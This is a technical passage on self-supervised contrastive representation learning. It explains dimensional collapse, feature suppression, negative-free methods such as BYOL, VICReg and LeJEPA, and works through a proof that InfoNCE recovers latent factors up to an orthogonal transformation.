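In a single layer, the growth rate would be σc, so two directions with the same c would keep their relative strength. In two layers, the stronger direction grows proportionally faster. Suppose c = 1 and two directions start with singular values of 1 and 0.5 in both layers. The whole network's sensitivities are the products, 1 and 0.25. By the time the first has grown to 100, the second has reached only 0.33, so the ratio between them has risen from 4 to about 300. The weaker direction has grown slightly, but it now contributes almost nothing to the variance of the output. In small experiments, adding layers made the collapse worse, and a similar collapse occurred with nonlinearities between the layers.

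### The projection head

After training, SimCLR's users discard the projection head and keep the encoder's output. Jing and colleagues found that this output collapsed when they trained the encoder without a head, but not with one. Their theory also suggested that a linear head needs to be only a low-rank diagonal matrix, because the layer before it can learn to align with it. They therefore proposed DirectCLR, which has no head and applies the loss to a fixed subset of the encoder's coordinates. They compared the methods by fitting a linear classifier to the encoder's full output on ImageNet.

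| Head during training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Two-layer nonlinear | 66.5% |
| None, loss on a fixed subset (DirectCLR) | 62.7% |
| Trainable linear | 61.1% |
| Trainable diagonal | 60.2% |
| Orthogonal | 52.2% |
| None | 51.5% |

The orthogonal head hardly helped, as expected, because rotating the outputs leaves every dot product unchanged. DirectCLR beat the linear head but not the nonlinear one, and the paper acknowledges that its theory does not fully explain why a nonlinear head prevents collapse. A classifier that used only DirectCLR's subset of coordinates reached 47.9% accuracy, which showed that the other coordinates matter too. Those coordinates receive useful content from an earlier layer through a connection that bypasses the network's last block. The last block then acts as a nonlinear head.

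Manna, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of the Projector in Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, found that removing the projection head made the encoder's final layer collapse but hardly changed the singular values of the layer before it. When they kept the head, very small singular values appeared in the head's own last layer. Collapse thus seems to concentrate in whichever layer feeds the loss, and the head protects the encoder by being that layer.

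Their linear analysis also shows that a direction can collapse for several reasons. The last layer's weights W may have shrunk, they may point along directions that the previous layer barely produces, or the incoming features may already have little variance there. The singular values of the output alone don't show which cause is responsible. Manna and colleagues addressed the first cause by penalising ‖WWᵀ − I‖² in the last layer only, which pushes the rows of W towards being perpendicular and of length 1. This raised SimCLR's accuracy on ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, by more than one percentage point.

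Whether dimensional collapse occurs also depends on the starting weights. Jiang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found in *Hard-Negative Sampling for Contrastive Learning* that an ordinary unsupervised contrastive loss did not lead to collapse from a suitable initialisation.

### Feature suppression

An encoder can use all its output dimensions and still fail to encode a factor. In *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021) proved that InfoNCE, in the limit of infinitely many negatives, can have optimal solutions that suppress a factor, meaning that the distribution of the encoder's outputs is the same whatever value the factor takes.

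Suppose, for example, that hue and orientation are independent, each is uniform on a circle, and augmentation changes neither. The encoder's outputs also lie on a circle. An encoder that outputs only the hue, or only the orientation, gives both members of every pair the same representation and spreads its outputs evenly, so no encoder can have a lower loss. In both cases the two singular values of the covariance are equal, so the test for dimensional collapse doesn't detect the missing factor. The example doesn't meet the conditions for recovering the factors, because neither factor varies within a pair and the output circle has too few dimensions to represent both.

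In practice, the encoder tends to keep whichever factor is easiest to learn. *Zero-Flow Encoders* (2026) describes an experiment that added a different watermark to each CIFAR-10 image. The encoder learned to match watermarks and SimCLR's loss quickly dropped to zero, so learning what the images showed could do little to reduce it further.

Robinson and colleagues trained 33 encoders with different settings on images that combined ten colours, ten shapes and ten textures. Encoders with a lower loss tended to represent colour better, but shape and texture worse. On photographs overlaid with handwritten digits, a lower loss was correlated with better recognition of the digits and worse recognition of the photographed objects. A lower contrastive loss therefore does not guarantee a better representation for a given task.

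Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher Contrastive Learning to Mitigate Feature Suppression*, use a broader definition. For a target quantity h(x) with mean zero, they compute the smallest error that any linear readout can achieve,

e(f) = inf_a E[(h(x) − aᵀ(f(x) − E f(x)))²],

and call the target suppressed if this error is above zero. A factor that survives only in a nonlinear form counts as suppressed under this definition, even though the information is still there. In their simulation, two coordinates determined an input's class and 16 contained noise. A nearest-neighbour classifier reached 58.0% on SimCLR's representation, close to the 50% expected from guessing, and 85.3% on the representation from their own method. These figures come from a single run, but the failure is easy to understand: the noise also distinguishes one input from another, so InfoNCE has no reason to ignore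 it.

Suppression also occurs in realistic training data. Tonmoy (2026), in *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume*, studied a model that matches sound clips with captions. Adding a large amount of speech to its training data raised its keyword recognition accuracy from 13.3% to 89.4% but lowered its emotion recognition accuracy from 34.8% to 21.1%. Further training on 29,428 clips whose captions named an emotion or a vocal sound such as laughter left emotion recognition accuracy at 21.0%. Training instead on 7,442 clips of actors speaking twelve fixed sentences in six emotions raised it to 50.8%.

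Tonmoy proposes that the encoder learns an attribute only if it needs that attribute to tell the negatives apart. If a caption describes a man yelling near ducks, the ducks are enough to identify the clip. When the actors repeat the same sentences, the encoder needs tone of voice. To test this, Tonmoy replaced the captions of the 29,428 clips with 16 that described only emotional tone. Emotion recognition averaged 31.0% over three runs, compared with 22.1% with the original captions, while keyword recognition fell from 93.0% to 90.3%. Tonmoy acknowledges that the new captions make the task resemble supervised emotion classification. The gain was also only about two points on a benchmark of improvised speech.

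### Hard negatives

If an encoder relies on an easy factor, one remedy is to choose negatives that match the anchor on that factor. Hard-negative sampling does this by favouring negatives whose representations are similar to the anchor's, for example by giving each candidate the weight exp(βf(x)·f(x⁻)). Raising β concentrates the repulsion on similar negatives, much as lowering the temperature does. If the encoder relies on colour, most negatives for a red object will also be red, so the encoder has to use shape or texture to find the positive.

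Robinson and colleagues found that using harder negatives or lowering the temperature improved the representation of shape and texture but worsened that of colour. They also proved, under the same conditions as before, that if the anchor, positive and negatives all share the value of a factor, every optimal encoder suppresses that factor. For example, representing colour doesn't help an encoder distinguish red objects from other red objects. Hard negatives can therefore change which factor the encoder suppresses without preventing suppression.

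Negatives that are merely similar may not even achieve that. When Tonmoy put clips with similar captions in the same batch, emotion recognition was 22.2%, compared with 23.1% for random batches. The captions still differed enough for the model to tell the clips apart by other means.

Robinson and colleagues proposed a different remedy, implicit feature modification. It lowers the positive's similarity by ε and raises each negative's by ε, which gives the loss

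L_ε = log( 1 + Σᵢ exp((sᵢ − s₊ + 2ε)/τ) ).

Training minimises the average of this loss and the ordinary one. The shift makes the task harder along whatever directions the encoder already uses, which encourages it to learn others. The shift improved the representation of colour, shape and texture together at all three temperatures tested. The benefit was smaller on ordinary photographs, where accuracy on ImageNet100 rose from 80.4% to at most 81.1%.

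Hard negatives are a better-supported remedy for dimensional collapse. Jiang and colleagues found that representations trained from random starting weights collapsed without hard negatives or without limits on the length of the outputs. With length limits and suitably hard negatives, training could reach an arrangement in which the class averages are equally far apart. With C classes, the outputs then span C − 1 dimensions, which is ideal for telling the classes apart. But all images of a class have the same representation, so any factor that varies only within a class is lost.

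### Why a missing factor cannot be recovered

If two images differ only in colour and have the same representation, any function of that representation gives the same result for both, so no rotation or linear probe (a linear model fitted to the representation) can recover the colour. By contrast, if an orthogonal matrix A has mixed position with colour, applying its inverse Aᵀ separates them again.

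The R² score does not change under rotation, but it falls when a factor is missing. If position (z₁) and colour (z₂) are independent and have equal variance, an encoder that keeps only position scores 1 for position and 0 for colour, while one that keeps only the combination (z₁ + z₂)/√2 scores 0.5 for each.

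## Preventing collapse without negative examples

Negatives stop an encoder from returning a constant, but some methods train on positive pairs alone. They prevent this collapse either through the way they update the network or through a penalty on the outputs of a whole batch.

### A predictor and a target that the gradient cannot change

*Bootstrap Your Own Latent* (Grill, Strub and colleagues, 2020) started from an experiment that trained one network to predict the outputs of another, whose weights were random and fixed. A linear classifier on the trained network reached 18.8% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 1.4% on the random network. The outputs of a poor network can therefore serve as targets for training a better one, which can then supply targets for an even better one.

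Their method, BYOL, repeats this continuously with two networks:

1. The online network maps one view x through an encoder and a projection head to a vector u. A small extra network, the predictor q, then maps u to q(u).
2. The target network has the same encoder and head but no predictor. It maps the other view x̃ to a vector v.
3. The loss is the squared distance between q(u) and v after rescaling both to length 1, which equals 2 − 2cos(q(u), v).
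4. Gradient descent changes only the online network. Blocking the gradient on the target side is known as a stop-gradient.
5. The target's weights ξ then move a little towards the online weights θ. At the start of training the update is ξ ← 0.996ξ + 0.004θ.

BYOL reached 74.3% accuracy on ImageNet without negative examples. Its loss is zero, the lowest possible value, if both networks always return the same vector. Unlike InfoNCE, this loss does not rule out complete collapse, so the training procedure has to prevent it.

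Grill and colleagues point out that the target's weights do not follow the gradient of the loss, so there is no reason to expect the two networks to reach a joint minimum. They also argue that collapse is unstable if the predictor is always optimal. Ignoring the rescaling, an optimal predictor returns the average v for a given u, and the remaining loss is the variance of v given u. Suppose v is a single Gaussian number with variance 1. If u is constant, the best prediction is the mean of v and the loss is 1. If u is also Gaussian and has correlation 0.5 with v, the loss is 0.75. The gradient therefore pushes the online network towards outputs that carry information about the target, and the moving average gradually passes that information to the target network.

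This argument fails if v is constant, because v then has zero variance whatever u is. Grill and colleagues acknowledge that such equilibria exist and only hypothesize that they are unstable. Their training runs never ended in one.

The predictor seems to be essential. *Run Away From your Teacher* (2020) found that without it, BYOL pulled positive pairs together too strongly and the uniformity of the representations worsened. Another experiment used a single matrix as the predictor and initialized it to the identity, so training began as if there were no predictor. The loss quickly approached zero and uniformity worsened for 10 to 20 epochs, but training then recovered. In 2021, Chen and He proposed SimSiam, which keeps the predictor and the stop-gradient but drops the moving average. According to *A Survey on Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2023), they got better results when they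 held the predictor's learning rate constant instead of reducing it during training. This fits the idea that the predictor has to keep adapting to the changing representations.

BYOL can still collapse on some data. Dinh and Vo (2026), in *The JEPA Paradox in Language*, trained it on three million English sentences. When each pair consisted of two copies of a sentence with different words masked, a classifier on the frozen encoder distinguished positive from negative film reviews with 50.2% accuracy, no better than guessing. Accuracy was 61.8% when they instead left one copy intact and replaced some words in the other with plausible alternatives.

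### Penalties on variance and covariance

Two methods from 2021 rule out collapse in the loss itself. Barlow Twins, by Zbontar and colleagues, computes the correlation Cᵢⱼ across a batch between coordinate i of one view's output and coordinate j of the other's. The loss is

L = Σᵢ (1 − Cᵢᵢ)² + λ Σᵢ≠ⱼ Cᵢⱼ².

The first sum is small only if each coordinate varies between images and agrees across the two views. A constant coordinate increases this sum because it has no correlation with anything. The second sum penalises coordinates that duplicate each other.

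VICReg, by Bardes and colleagues, separates these demands into three terms. It penalises the squared distance between the members of a pair, any coordinate whose standard deviation falls below a threshold (usually 1), and the squared covariance between different coordinates. A constant encoder makes the first term zero but gets the largest possible variance penalty. The earlier example (t, t), whose outputs all lie on a diagonal line, avoids the variance penalty but not the covariance penalty. VICReg therefore discourages both complete and dimensional collapse.

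But covariance measures only linear relations. Let t be a standard Gaussian variable, and suppose the encoder returns (t, (t² − 1)/√2). Both coordinates have variance 1 and their covariance is zero, so VICReg's variance and covariance penalties are zero. Yet all the outputs lie on a parabola, and the first coordinate determines the second, so the second adds no information.

Barlow Twins (64.3%) and VICReg (63.1%) both did better than BYOL in Dinh and Vo's experiment with masked sentences. A BERT model, which learns by predicting the missing words themselves, reached 81.9%.

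### One objective with several estimates of entropy

Mikulasch and Zenke derive most of these methods from one objective, which they call latent distribution matching. The researcher chooses a model P of how the representations r and r̃ of a positive pair should be distributed. Training then brings their actual distribution R as close as possible to P by maximising

−KL(R ‖ P) = E[log P(r, r̃)] + H(r, r̃).

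KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only if the two distributions match. The likelihood term E[log P(r, r̃)] favors pairs to which the model gives high probability, usually those that are close together, while the entropy H(r, r̃) favors representations that are spread out. A constant encoder may have a very high likelihood, but its entropy is minus infinity, so it cannot be optimal.

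Nobody can compute the entropy of a trained encoder's outputs exactly, so each method estimates it from a batch. SimCLR and VICReg correspond to a variant of the objective that replaces the joint entropy H(r, r̃) with 2H(r), assuming both views have the same distribution. They differ in the model P and in how they estimate H(r).

For SimCLR, the model spreads representations evenly over a sphere and gives r̃ a density proportional to exp(r·r̃/τ) around r. Its log-likelihood is r·r̃/τ plus a constant. To estimate the entropy, we place a bump of the same shape on every representation and measure how high the bumps pile up at each point. If r⁻ is the representation of a random image, this gives

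E[r·r̃]/τ − 2 E_r log E_r⁻ exp(r·r⁻/τ).

These are the alignment and uniformity terms of the InfoNCE limit, except that uniformity has twice the weight and the signs are reversed because this objective is maximised.

For VICReg, the model has no preferred region and gives r̃ a Gaussian distribution around r with variance σ² in every direction. The entropy estimate treats the outputs as Gaussian, so it depends only on their covariance matrix C. The objective becomes

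−E‖r − r̃‖²/(2σ²) + log det C.

With two coordinates that have variances a and b and correlation ρ,

log det C = log a + log b + log(1 − ρ²).

This is minus infinity if either coordinate is constant or if the outputs lie on a line. For small ρ the last term is about −ρ², so maximising the expression raises the variances and pushes the correlation towards zero, much like VICReg's penalties. The parabola's covariance matrix is the identity, so the formula gives it the entropy of a standard two-dimensional Gaussian, although the true entropy of points on a curve is minus infinity.

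BYOL and SimSiam fit the original objective, which includes joint entropy. A squared-error loss ‖q(r) − r̃‖² would normally pull the prediction q(r) and r̃ towards each other. The stop-gradient removes the pull on r̃, which has the same effect as adding a force that pushes r̃ away from its prediction. Mikulasch and Zenke show that this force approximately maximises the entropy of r̃ given r if the predictor matches the true distribution of r̃ given r. The predictor therefore has to learn faster than the encoder. This supports Grill and colleagues' view that the moving average helps mainly by keeping the predictor close to optimal.

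The two versions of the objective differ by the mutual information, since H(r, r̃) = 2H(r) − I(r; r̃). Mikulasch and Zenke trained both versions with every combination of two output spaces and three entropy estimates. The table gives the accuracy of a linear classifier on ImageNet100.

| Output space | Entropy estimate | Without added mutual information | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbounded | Kernel density | 72.6% | 72.7% |
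| Unbounded | Nearest neighbours | 74.3% | 73.7% |
| Unbounded | Gaussian | 75.9% | 74.7% (VICReg) |
| Sphere | Kernel density | 72.1% | 73.1% (SimCLR) |
| Sphere | Nearest neighbours | 72.6% | 73.3% |
| Sphere | Gaussian | 73.0% | 72.3% |

Adding mutual information raised accuracy in three rows and lowered it in three, by at most 1.2 points. In unbounded space, switching the entropy estimate changed accuracy by up to 3.3 points, and the Gaussian estimate was again the best on CIFAR-100.

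### Testing random projections against a Gaussian

A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) learns by predicting the representation of one view from that of another, instead of predicting raw pixels. Most JEPAs rely on a stop-gradient and a moving average to avoid collapse. In *LeJEPA*, Balestriero and LeCun (2025) replaced both by explicitly training the representations to follow a standard Gaussian distribution, which has variance 1 in every direction. They argue that this distribution minimises the worst-case error when the representation's future tasks are unknown.

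Their regulariser, SIGReg, relies on the Cramér–Wold theorem, by which two distributions are identical if their projections onto every line are identical. One evaluation on a batch of N representations works as follows:

1. Draw random directions a, each a vector of length 1. The published code uses 256 by default and draws new ones at every training step.
2. Project every representation onto each direction, which turns the batch into N numbers a·r per direction.
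3. For each direction, average exp(it a·r) over the batch at 17 values of t between −5 and 5, where i is the imaginary unit. As a function of t, this average is called the empirical characteristic function.
4. Take its squared difference from exp(−t²/2), the characteristic function of a standard Gaussian. Weight the result by exp(−t²/2), integrate over t and multiply by N. This is the Epps–Pulley test for a Gaussian.
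5. Average the results over all directions.

If an encoder maps every image to the origin, all projections are zero and the average in step 3 is 1 for every t. With 256 images, the statistic is about 105, compared with about 1.1 for Gaussian samples. Any other constant output gives a higher value. SIGReg also penalises the parabola, because projections onto its second axis never fall below −0.71, whereas 24% of a standard Gaussian lies below that value.

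Balestriero and LeCun considered matching moments such as the variance and skewness instead. They rejected this because different distributions can share any finite number of moments, and high moments make the gradients unstable. They also tested SIGReg on 100 samples from a 1,024-dimensional Gaussian after rearranging two of the coordinates into an X shape without changing their covariance. With only ten random directions per step, gradient descent turned the X back into a round cloud. The full LeJEPA loss adds SIGReg to an alignment term and needs no negatives, predictor or stop-gradient. A linear classifier on the features of a large LeJEPA model reached 79% accuracy on ImageNet.

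### Limits of SIGReg

With unlimited data and directions, only a standard Gaussian passes the test, which rules out dimensional collapse too. But training batches are finite, and a finite batch can pass despite dimensional collapse. *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* (Das and Chaudhari, 2026) constructed batches of 256 representations with 64 coordinates each, confined them to a lower-dimensional subspace, and adjusted them to minimise SIGReg. All the batches that filled 48 dimensions passed the test at the usual 5% level, as did 90% of those that filled 32.

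Using more directions did not help, but larger batches did. If Gaussian representations fill r of d dimensions and keep the same total variance, the variance of their projections differs between random directions with a standard deviation of

√(2(d − r)/(r(d + 2))).

For d = 64 and r = 48 this is 0.10. The variance measured from 256 samples of a true Gaussian has a random error of about √(2/256) ≈ 0.09, so the collapse is hard to distinguish from noise. With 1,024 samples the error falls to 0.04, and the test rejected the batches that filled 48 dimensions. These batches were built to defeat SIGReg, so they do not by themselves show that training produces such outputs. But Das and Chaudhari found that the effective dimension of trained LeJEPA representations stayed well below the number of coordinates throughout training.

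They also argue that a Gaussian is the wrong target for real images. In a standard Gaussian, a vector's length is independent of its direction, but the alignment term works against this independence. If all views of image k have length ρₖ, the alignment loss is proportional to Σₖ ρₖ²Dₖ, where Dₖ measures how much the directions of its views disagree. Suppose a clear image has D = 0.1, an ambiguous one has D = 1, and the available lengths are 1 and 2. The sum is 4.1 if the ambiguous image gets the longer vector and 1.4 if it gets the shorter one. Training therefore favours short vectors for ambiguous images, which tend to lie in directions between classes.

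Das and Chaudhari tested this by splitting the Gaussian target into conditions on length, direction and their independence. Enforcing all three gave 80.0% accuracy on ImageNet-100, compared with 78.9% for SIGReg. Dropping the independence condition raised accuracy to 81.0%, and PolarReg, a refinement of this two-condition method, reached 82.4%. They prove that matching only the lengths and directions still prevents collapse. In 256 dimensions, for example, every eigenvalue of the second-moment matrix (the covariance matrix when the mean is zero) stays within 0.125 of 1.

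An encoder can also satisfy SIGReg while dropping a factor that matters. *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (Toso, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from control. The state of a machine has a stable part that settles by itself and an unstable part that grows unless a controller corrects it. If the stable part evolves independently of the unstable one, an encoder can keep only the stable part and rescale it to a standard Gaussian. It then predicts the next representation perfectly and minimises SIGReg, but no controller can stabilise the machine from that representation. In a simulation of a cart balancing a pole, a controller using a representation trained with SIGReg failed to stabilise the system. Training the model to reconstruct the actions taken between two representations preserved the unstable part.

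Language raises a different problem because several words can fit the same context. In "The soup was ___", both "hot" and "cold" are plausible, but a predictor trained with squared error returns the average of their representations, which may not correspond to any word. The encoder can reduce the error by moving the two representations together, but this removes the distinction between the words. Dinh and Vo trained a text JEPA with a stop-gradient and a moving average but without SIGReg, and its representations eventually pointed in almost the same direction for every input.

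They argue that SIGReg would prevent this collapse without making the missing words predictable. The total covariance of the target representations is

Cov(r) = E[Cov(r | context)] + Cov(E[r | context]).

The total variation in the representation is the sum of the variation that remains once the context is known and the variation that the context explains. SIGReg constrains only this total, so a representation made almost entirely of noise unrelated to the context could satisfy it. Such a representation would have a high prediction loss, so it does not follow that training would produce one. Dinh and Vo leave the experiment with SIGReg to future work.

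### A Gaussian spiral

Even if the outputs are exactly Gaussian and no factor is missing, the encoder may still have distorted the factors. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, illustrate this with a map that turns each point about the origin through 180 degrees for every unit of distance from it:

h(z) = R(π‖z‖)z,

where R(θ) is a rotation through the angle θ. Suppose position and colour are independent standard Gaussian variables, and consider a row of objects with average colour. The map sends (0.5, 0) to (0, 0.5), (1, 0) to (−1, 0), (1.5, 0) to (0, −1.5) and (2, 0) back to itself. A straight line of objects that differ only in position becomes a spiral.

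Like the earlier map that rotated each point by its squared distance from the origin, this one leaves the Gaussian distribution unchanged. The outputs therefore have the same covariance as the true factors and the same expected SIGReg score. The map is also invertible, so it loses no information. But a linear regression on the outputs would explain only about 1% of the variance in position or colour, so preventing collapse does not guarantee recovery of the factors.

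SIGReg does not penalise the spiral at all, so ruling it out takes positive pairs, as with the earlier map. At distance r from the origin, the spiral map stretches a small outward step by a factor of √(1 + π²r²). If pairs differ by very small steps, with every direction equally likely, the map makes the average squared distance within a pair about 11 times (exactly 1 + π²) as large as it is for the true factors. The alignment term therefore penalises the spiral heavily.

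Klindt and colleagues tested this by using the spiral as the mixing function. The observations were already Gaussian, so an encoder that returned them unchanged would have satisfied SIGReg. When trained with both terms, the encoder instead unwound the spiral and recovered the factors up to a rotation, as their theorem for Gaussian factors predicts.

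## The theorem that contrastive learning recovers factors up to an orthogonal transformation

Positive pairs rule out the Gaussian spiral when a SIGReg penalty prevents collapse. Zimmermann and colleagues proved that with InfoNCE, under certain assumptions about the data, positive pairs rule out every distortion except rotations and reflections. The easy part of the proof shows that rotations and reflections always remain, and the hard part shows that no other distortion does.

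### Why rotations always remain

InfoNCE depends on the representations only through their dot products. Suppose we multiply every representation by the same orthogonal matrix A. Because AᵀA = I,

(Af(x))·(Af(x̃)) = f(x)ᵀAᵀAf(x̃) = f(x)·f(x̃).

Rotating or reflecting all of an encoder's outputs together leaves their similarities unchanged, so the InfoNCE loss is unchanged too. This holds for any images, any rule for making pairs, any temperature and any number of negatives. If an encoder f is optimal, then every rotated or reflected copy Af is also optimal, provided the network can represent it. A theorem based only on the value of InfoNCE therefore cannot guarantee more than recovery up to an orthogonal transformation.

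The hard half needs assumptions about the data, because without them an encoder that distorts the factors could have the lowest loss.

### The assumptions

Suppose each image shows a clock with a single hand, and the images differ only in the hand's angle θ. We can write the latent factors as z = (cos θ, sin θ), a point on a circle of radius 1. The theorem covers the N-dimensional case, where z is a vector of length 1 and so lies on a sphere. Zimmermann and colleagues chose a sphere because most contrastive encoders rescale their outputs to a fixed length. The earlier example of position and colour does not fit this setting, because two factors that vary independently fill a flat region, whereas the squares of the coordinates on a sphere must add up to 1.

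The theorem makes eight assumptions:

1. The factors are uniform on the sphere, and the negatives come from the same distribution.
2. The positive's factors z̃ follow a von Mises–Fisher distribution centred on z.
3. The mixing function g is injective on the sphere.
4. The encoder's output has N coordinates, like z, and a fixed length of √(τκ), where κ describes the positive pairs.
5. The encoder is flexible enough to represent whatever function the optimum requires.
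6. The number of negatives M tends to infinity, and the loss is an average over the whole data distribution.
7. Training reaches a global minimum of this loss.
8. The encoder f and the recovery map h = f∘g are differentiable.

The von Mises–Fisher distribution plays the role of a round Gaussian on a sphere. Its density is

p(z̃ | z) = exp(κ z·z̃) / C_p,

where κ > 0 is the concentration and the constant C_p makes the density integrate to 1. The density depends only on the angle between the two vectors, so no direction away from z is more likely than another. The link to the Gaussian follows from ‖z̃ − z‖² = 2 − 2z·z̃, which holds for vectors of length 1. A Gaussian density around z is proportional to exp(−‖z̃ − z‖²/(2σ²)), and on the sphere this is proportional to exp(z·z̃/σ²). The concentration κ therefore corresponds to 1/σ².

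For the clock with κ = 2, the density per radian is 0.52 at the anchor's angle, 0.07 at 90 degrees from it and 0.009 on the opposite side. The average cosine between the members of a pair is 0.70. A larger κ brings them closer, and at κ = 0 they are unrelated.

### Step one: the loss becomes a cross-entropy

With many negatives, InfoNCE separates into alignment and uniformity. Since f(x) = h(z), we can write that limit in terms of the factors:

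L − log M → −(1/τ) E[h(z)·h(z̃)] + E_z log E_z⁻ exp(h(z)·h(z⁻)/τ).

*Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere* also shows that the remaining error in this limit shrinks at least as fast as a constant times 1/√M, where M is the number of negatives, so quadrupling M halves the bound.

Any encoder implies a guess about where the partners of z lie. We can write this guess as a probability density,

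q_h(z̃ | z) = exp(h(z)·h(z̃)/τ) / C_h(z), where C_h(z) = ∫ exp(h(z)·h(z′)/τ) dz′.

The value of q_h is high wherever z̃ and z have similar representations. Nobody computes q_h during training, because z is unknown, but the proof uses it.

The cross-entropy H(p, q_h) measures how badly the guess q_h predicts partners that really follow p. It is the average of −log q_h(z̃ | z) over those partners. Averaging over z as well gives

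E_z H(p, q_h) = −(1/τ) E[h(z)·h(z̃)] + E_z log C_h(z).

The first term is the alignment term of the loss. The second resembles the uniformity term but contains an integral over the sphere instead of an average over negatives. If |Z| is the surface area of the sphere (2π for the circle), a uniform negative has density 1/|Z|, so

C_h(z) = |Z| · E_z⁻ exp(h(z)·h(z⁻)/τ).

The two expressions therefore differ only by the constant log |Z|:

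L − log M + log |Z| → E_z H(p, q_h).

This is Theorem 1 of Zimmermann and colleagues. Neither log M nor log |Z| depends on the encoder, so in the limit, minimising InfoNCE is the same as minimising the cross-entropy.

### Step two: the best encoder preserves dot products

The cross-entropy is the entropy of p plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(p ‖ q_h). The entropy does not depend on the encoder, and the divergence is zero if q_h equals p and positive otherwise. If some encoder makes the two distributions equal, then every encoder that minimizes the cross-entropy globally does too.

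One encoder that achieves this is f(x) = √(τκ) g⁻¹(x), which undoes the mixing and rescales the result. It gives h(z) = √(τκ) z, so the exponent in q_h is τκ z·z̃/τ = κ z·z̃, the same as in p. The inverse g⁻¹ exists because g is injective, and we assumed an encoder that is flexible enough to represent it and has N output coordinates.

Now take any encoder at the global minimum. Since p = q_h,

exp(κ z·z̃) / C_p = exp(h(z)·h(z̃)/τ) / C_h(z).

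Strictly, two densities that match may still differ on a set of probability zero, but if h is continuous the equation holds for all z and z̃. We can therefore set z̃ = z. On the left, z·z = 1. On the right, h(z)·h(z) is the squared length of the output, τκ. Both exponentials become exp(κ), which leaves C_h(z) = C_p. After cancelling the constants and taking logarithms, we get

h(z)·h(z̃) = τκ z·z̃.

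The encoder therefore preserves every dot product up to the constant factor τκ. The paper prints this equation without the τ, as h(z)·h(z̃) = κ z·z̃. That is correct only if τ = 1, because setting z̃ = z gives h(z) a squared length of κ, while the paper sets the radius to √(τκ). The missing τ does not affect the theorem, since the next step works for any positive constant.

### Step three: a map that preserves dot products is orthogonal

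Write r = √(τκ) for the length of the outputs, and let e₁, …, e_N be the unit vectors along the axes of the latent space. Define aᵢ = h(eᵢ)/r. Then

aᵢ·aⱼ = h(eᵢ)·h(eⱼ)/r² = eᵢ·eⱼ,

so the vectors a₁, …, a_N are also perpendicular and of length 1. There are N of them in a space of N dimensions, so they form a complete set of axes for the representation. For any other z, the coordinate of h(z)/r along aᵢ is

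(h(z)/r)·aᵢ = h(z)·h(eᵢ)/r² = z·eᵢ = zᵢ.

The representation therefore has the same coordinates as z, but along different axes:

h(z) = r(z₁a₁ + … + z_N a_N) = √(τκ) Az,

where the columns of A are a₁, …, a_N. These columns are perpendicular and of length 1, so A is orthogonal. This is Theorem 2 of Zimmermann and colleagues: under the eight assumptions, the encoder recovers the factors up to an orthogonal transformation and a constant scale.

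On the clock, the representations of two hand positions determine all the others. Suppose r = 1 and the encoder sends the hand at 0 degrees to (0.8, 0.6). It must send the hand at 90 degrees to a perpendicular vector of length 1, which can only be (−0.6, 0.8) or (0.6, −0.8). In the first case the encoder rotates the dial by about 37 degrees, and in the second it also reverses the direction in which angles increase. Every other hand position is a linear combination of the positions at 0 and 90 degrees, so its representation is the same combination of their representations.

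Zimmermann and colleagues prove this step with derivatives instead. For r = 1, differentiating h(z)·h(z̃) = z·z̃ with respect to z and then z̃ gives

J(z)ᵀJ(z̃) = I,

where J is the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of h. Holding z fixed shows that J(z̃) must be the same matrix for every z̃, and the equation then makes that matrix orthogonal.

The derivative proof uses the full Jacobian of h, which includes how h changes when z moves off the sphere. The dot-product equation holds only on the sphere, so it gives no information about that change. We can fix this by extending h to all non-zero vectors x with H(x) = ‖x‖ h(x/‖x‖). H preserves dot products off the sphere as well, so the derivative argument applies to H.

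### Comparing encoders on the clock

With κ = 2 and τ = 0.5, the required length √(τκ) is 1. Two hands 60 degrees apart, at z = (1, 0) and z̃ ≈ (0.5, 0.87), have a dot product of 0.5. The rotation above sends them to (0.8, 0.6) and about (−0.12, 0.99), whose dot product is also 0.5. The exponent in q_h is therefore 0.5/0.5 = 1, the same as the exponent in p, κ z·z̃ = 2 × 0.5 = 1.

We can also compare the limiting loss of this encoder with that of three others, each with outputs of length 1:

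| Encoder | Average cosine within a pair | Limit of L − log M | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| True angle, possibly rotated or reflected | 0.70 | −0.57 | 1.27 |
| Half of the dial reversed | 0.46 | −0.09 | 1.74 |
| Constant output | 1.00 | 0 | 1.84 |
| Angle doubled | 0.30 | 0.22 | 2.06 |

The second encoder sends every angle θ between 0 and 180 degrees to 180 − θ and leaves the other half of the dial unchanged. It loses no information and spreads its outputs evenly around the circle. But hands at 10 and 350 degrees, which are 20 degrees apart, end up on opposite sides, at 170 and 350 degrees. Many positive pairs cross one of the two breaks, at 0 and 180 degrees, which lowers the average cosine and raises the loss.

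The angle-doubling encoder also spreads its outputs evenly, but its loss is even higher than the constant encoder's because it doubles the angle within every pair. It also gives opposite hands the same representation.

The lowest cross-entropy, 1.27, is the entropy of the von Mises–Fisher distribution, so no encoder can do better. The constant encoder predicts a uniform distribution of partners around the dial, which gives a cross-entropy of log 2π ≈ 1.84. The difference between these values, 0.57, is the mutual information between the members of a pair. The half-reversed encoder preserves all of this mutual information, but its cross-entropy is still well above 1.27.

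### The length of the outputs

The proof fixes the length of the outputs at √(τκ), but κ is unknown for real data. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest adding a trainable scale as the encoder's last operation. If the length r can vary, the condition q_h = p determines it.

For outputs of any length r, matching the two conditionals and taking logarithms gives

h(z)·h(z̃) = τκ z·z̃ + b(z), where b(z) = τ log(C_h(z)/C_p).

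Setting z̃ = z shows that b(z) = r² − τκ, which is the same number b for every z. Let m be the average output over the whole sphere. The average of z̃ is zero, so averaging the equation over z̃ gives h(z)·m = b. Averaging over z as well gives ‖m‖² = b. It follows that

(h(z) − m)·m = 0 and (h(z) − m)·(h(z̃) − m) = τκ z·z̃.

By the argument of step three, the shifted outputs h(z) − m point in N mutually perpendicular directions as z runs through the axes of the latent space. They are also all perpendicular to m. An N-dimensional space cannot contain N + 1 mutually perpendicular nonzero vectors, so m must be zero. Then b = 0 and r² = τκ.

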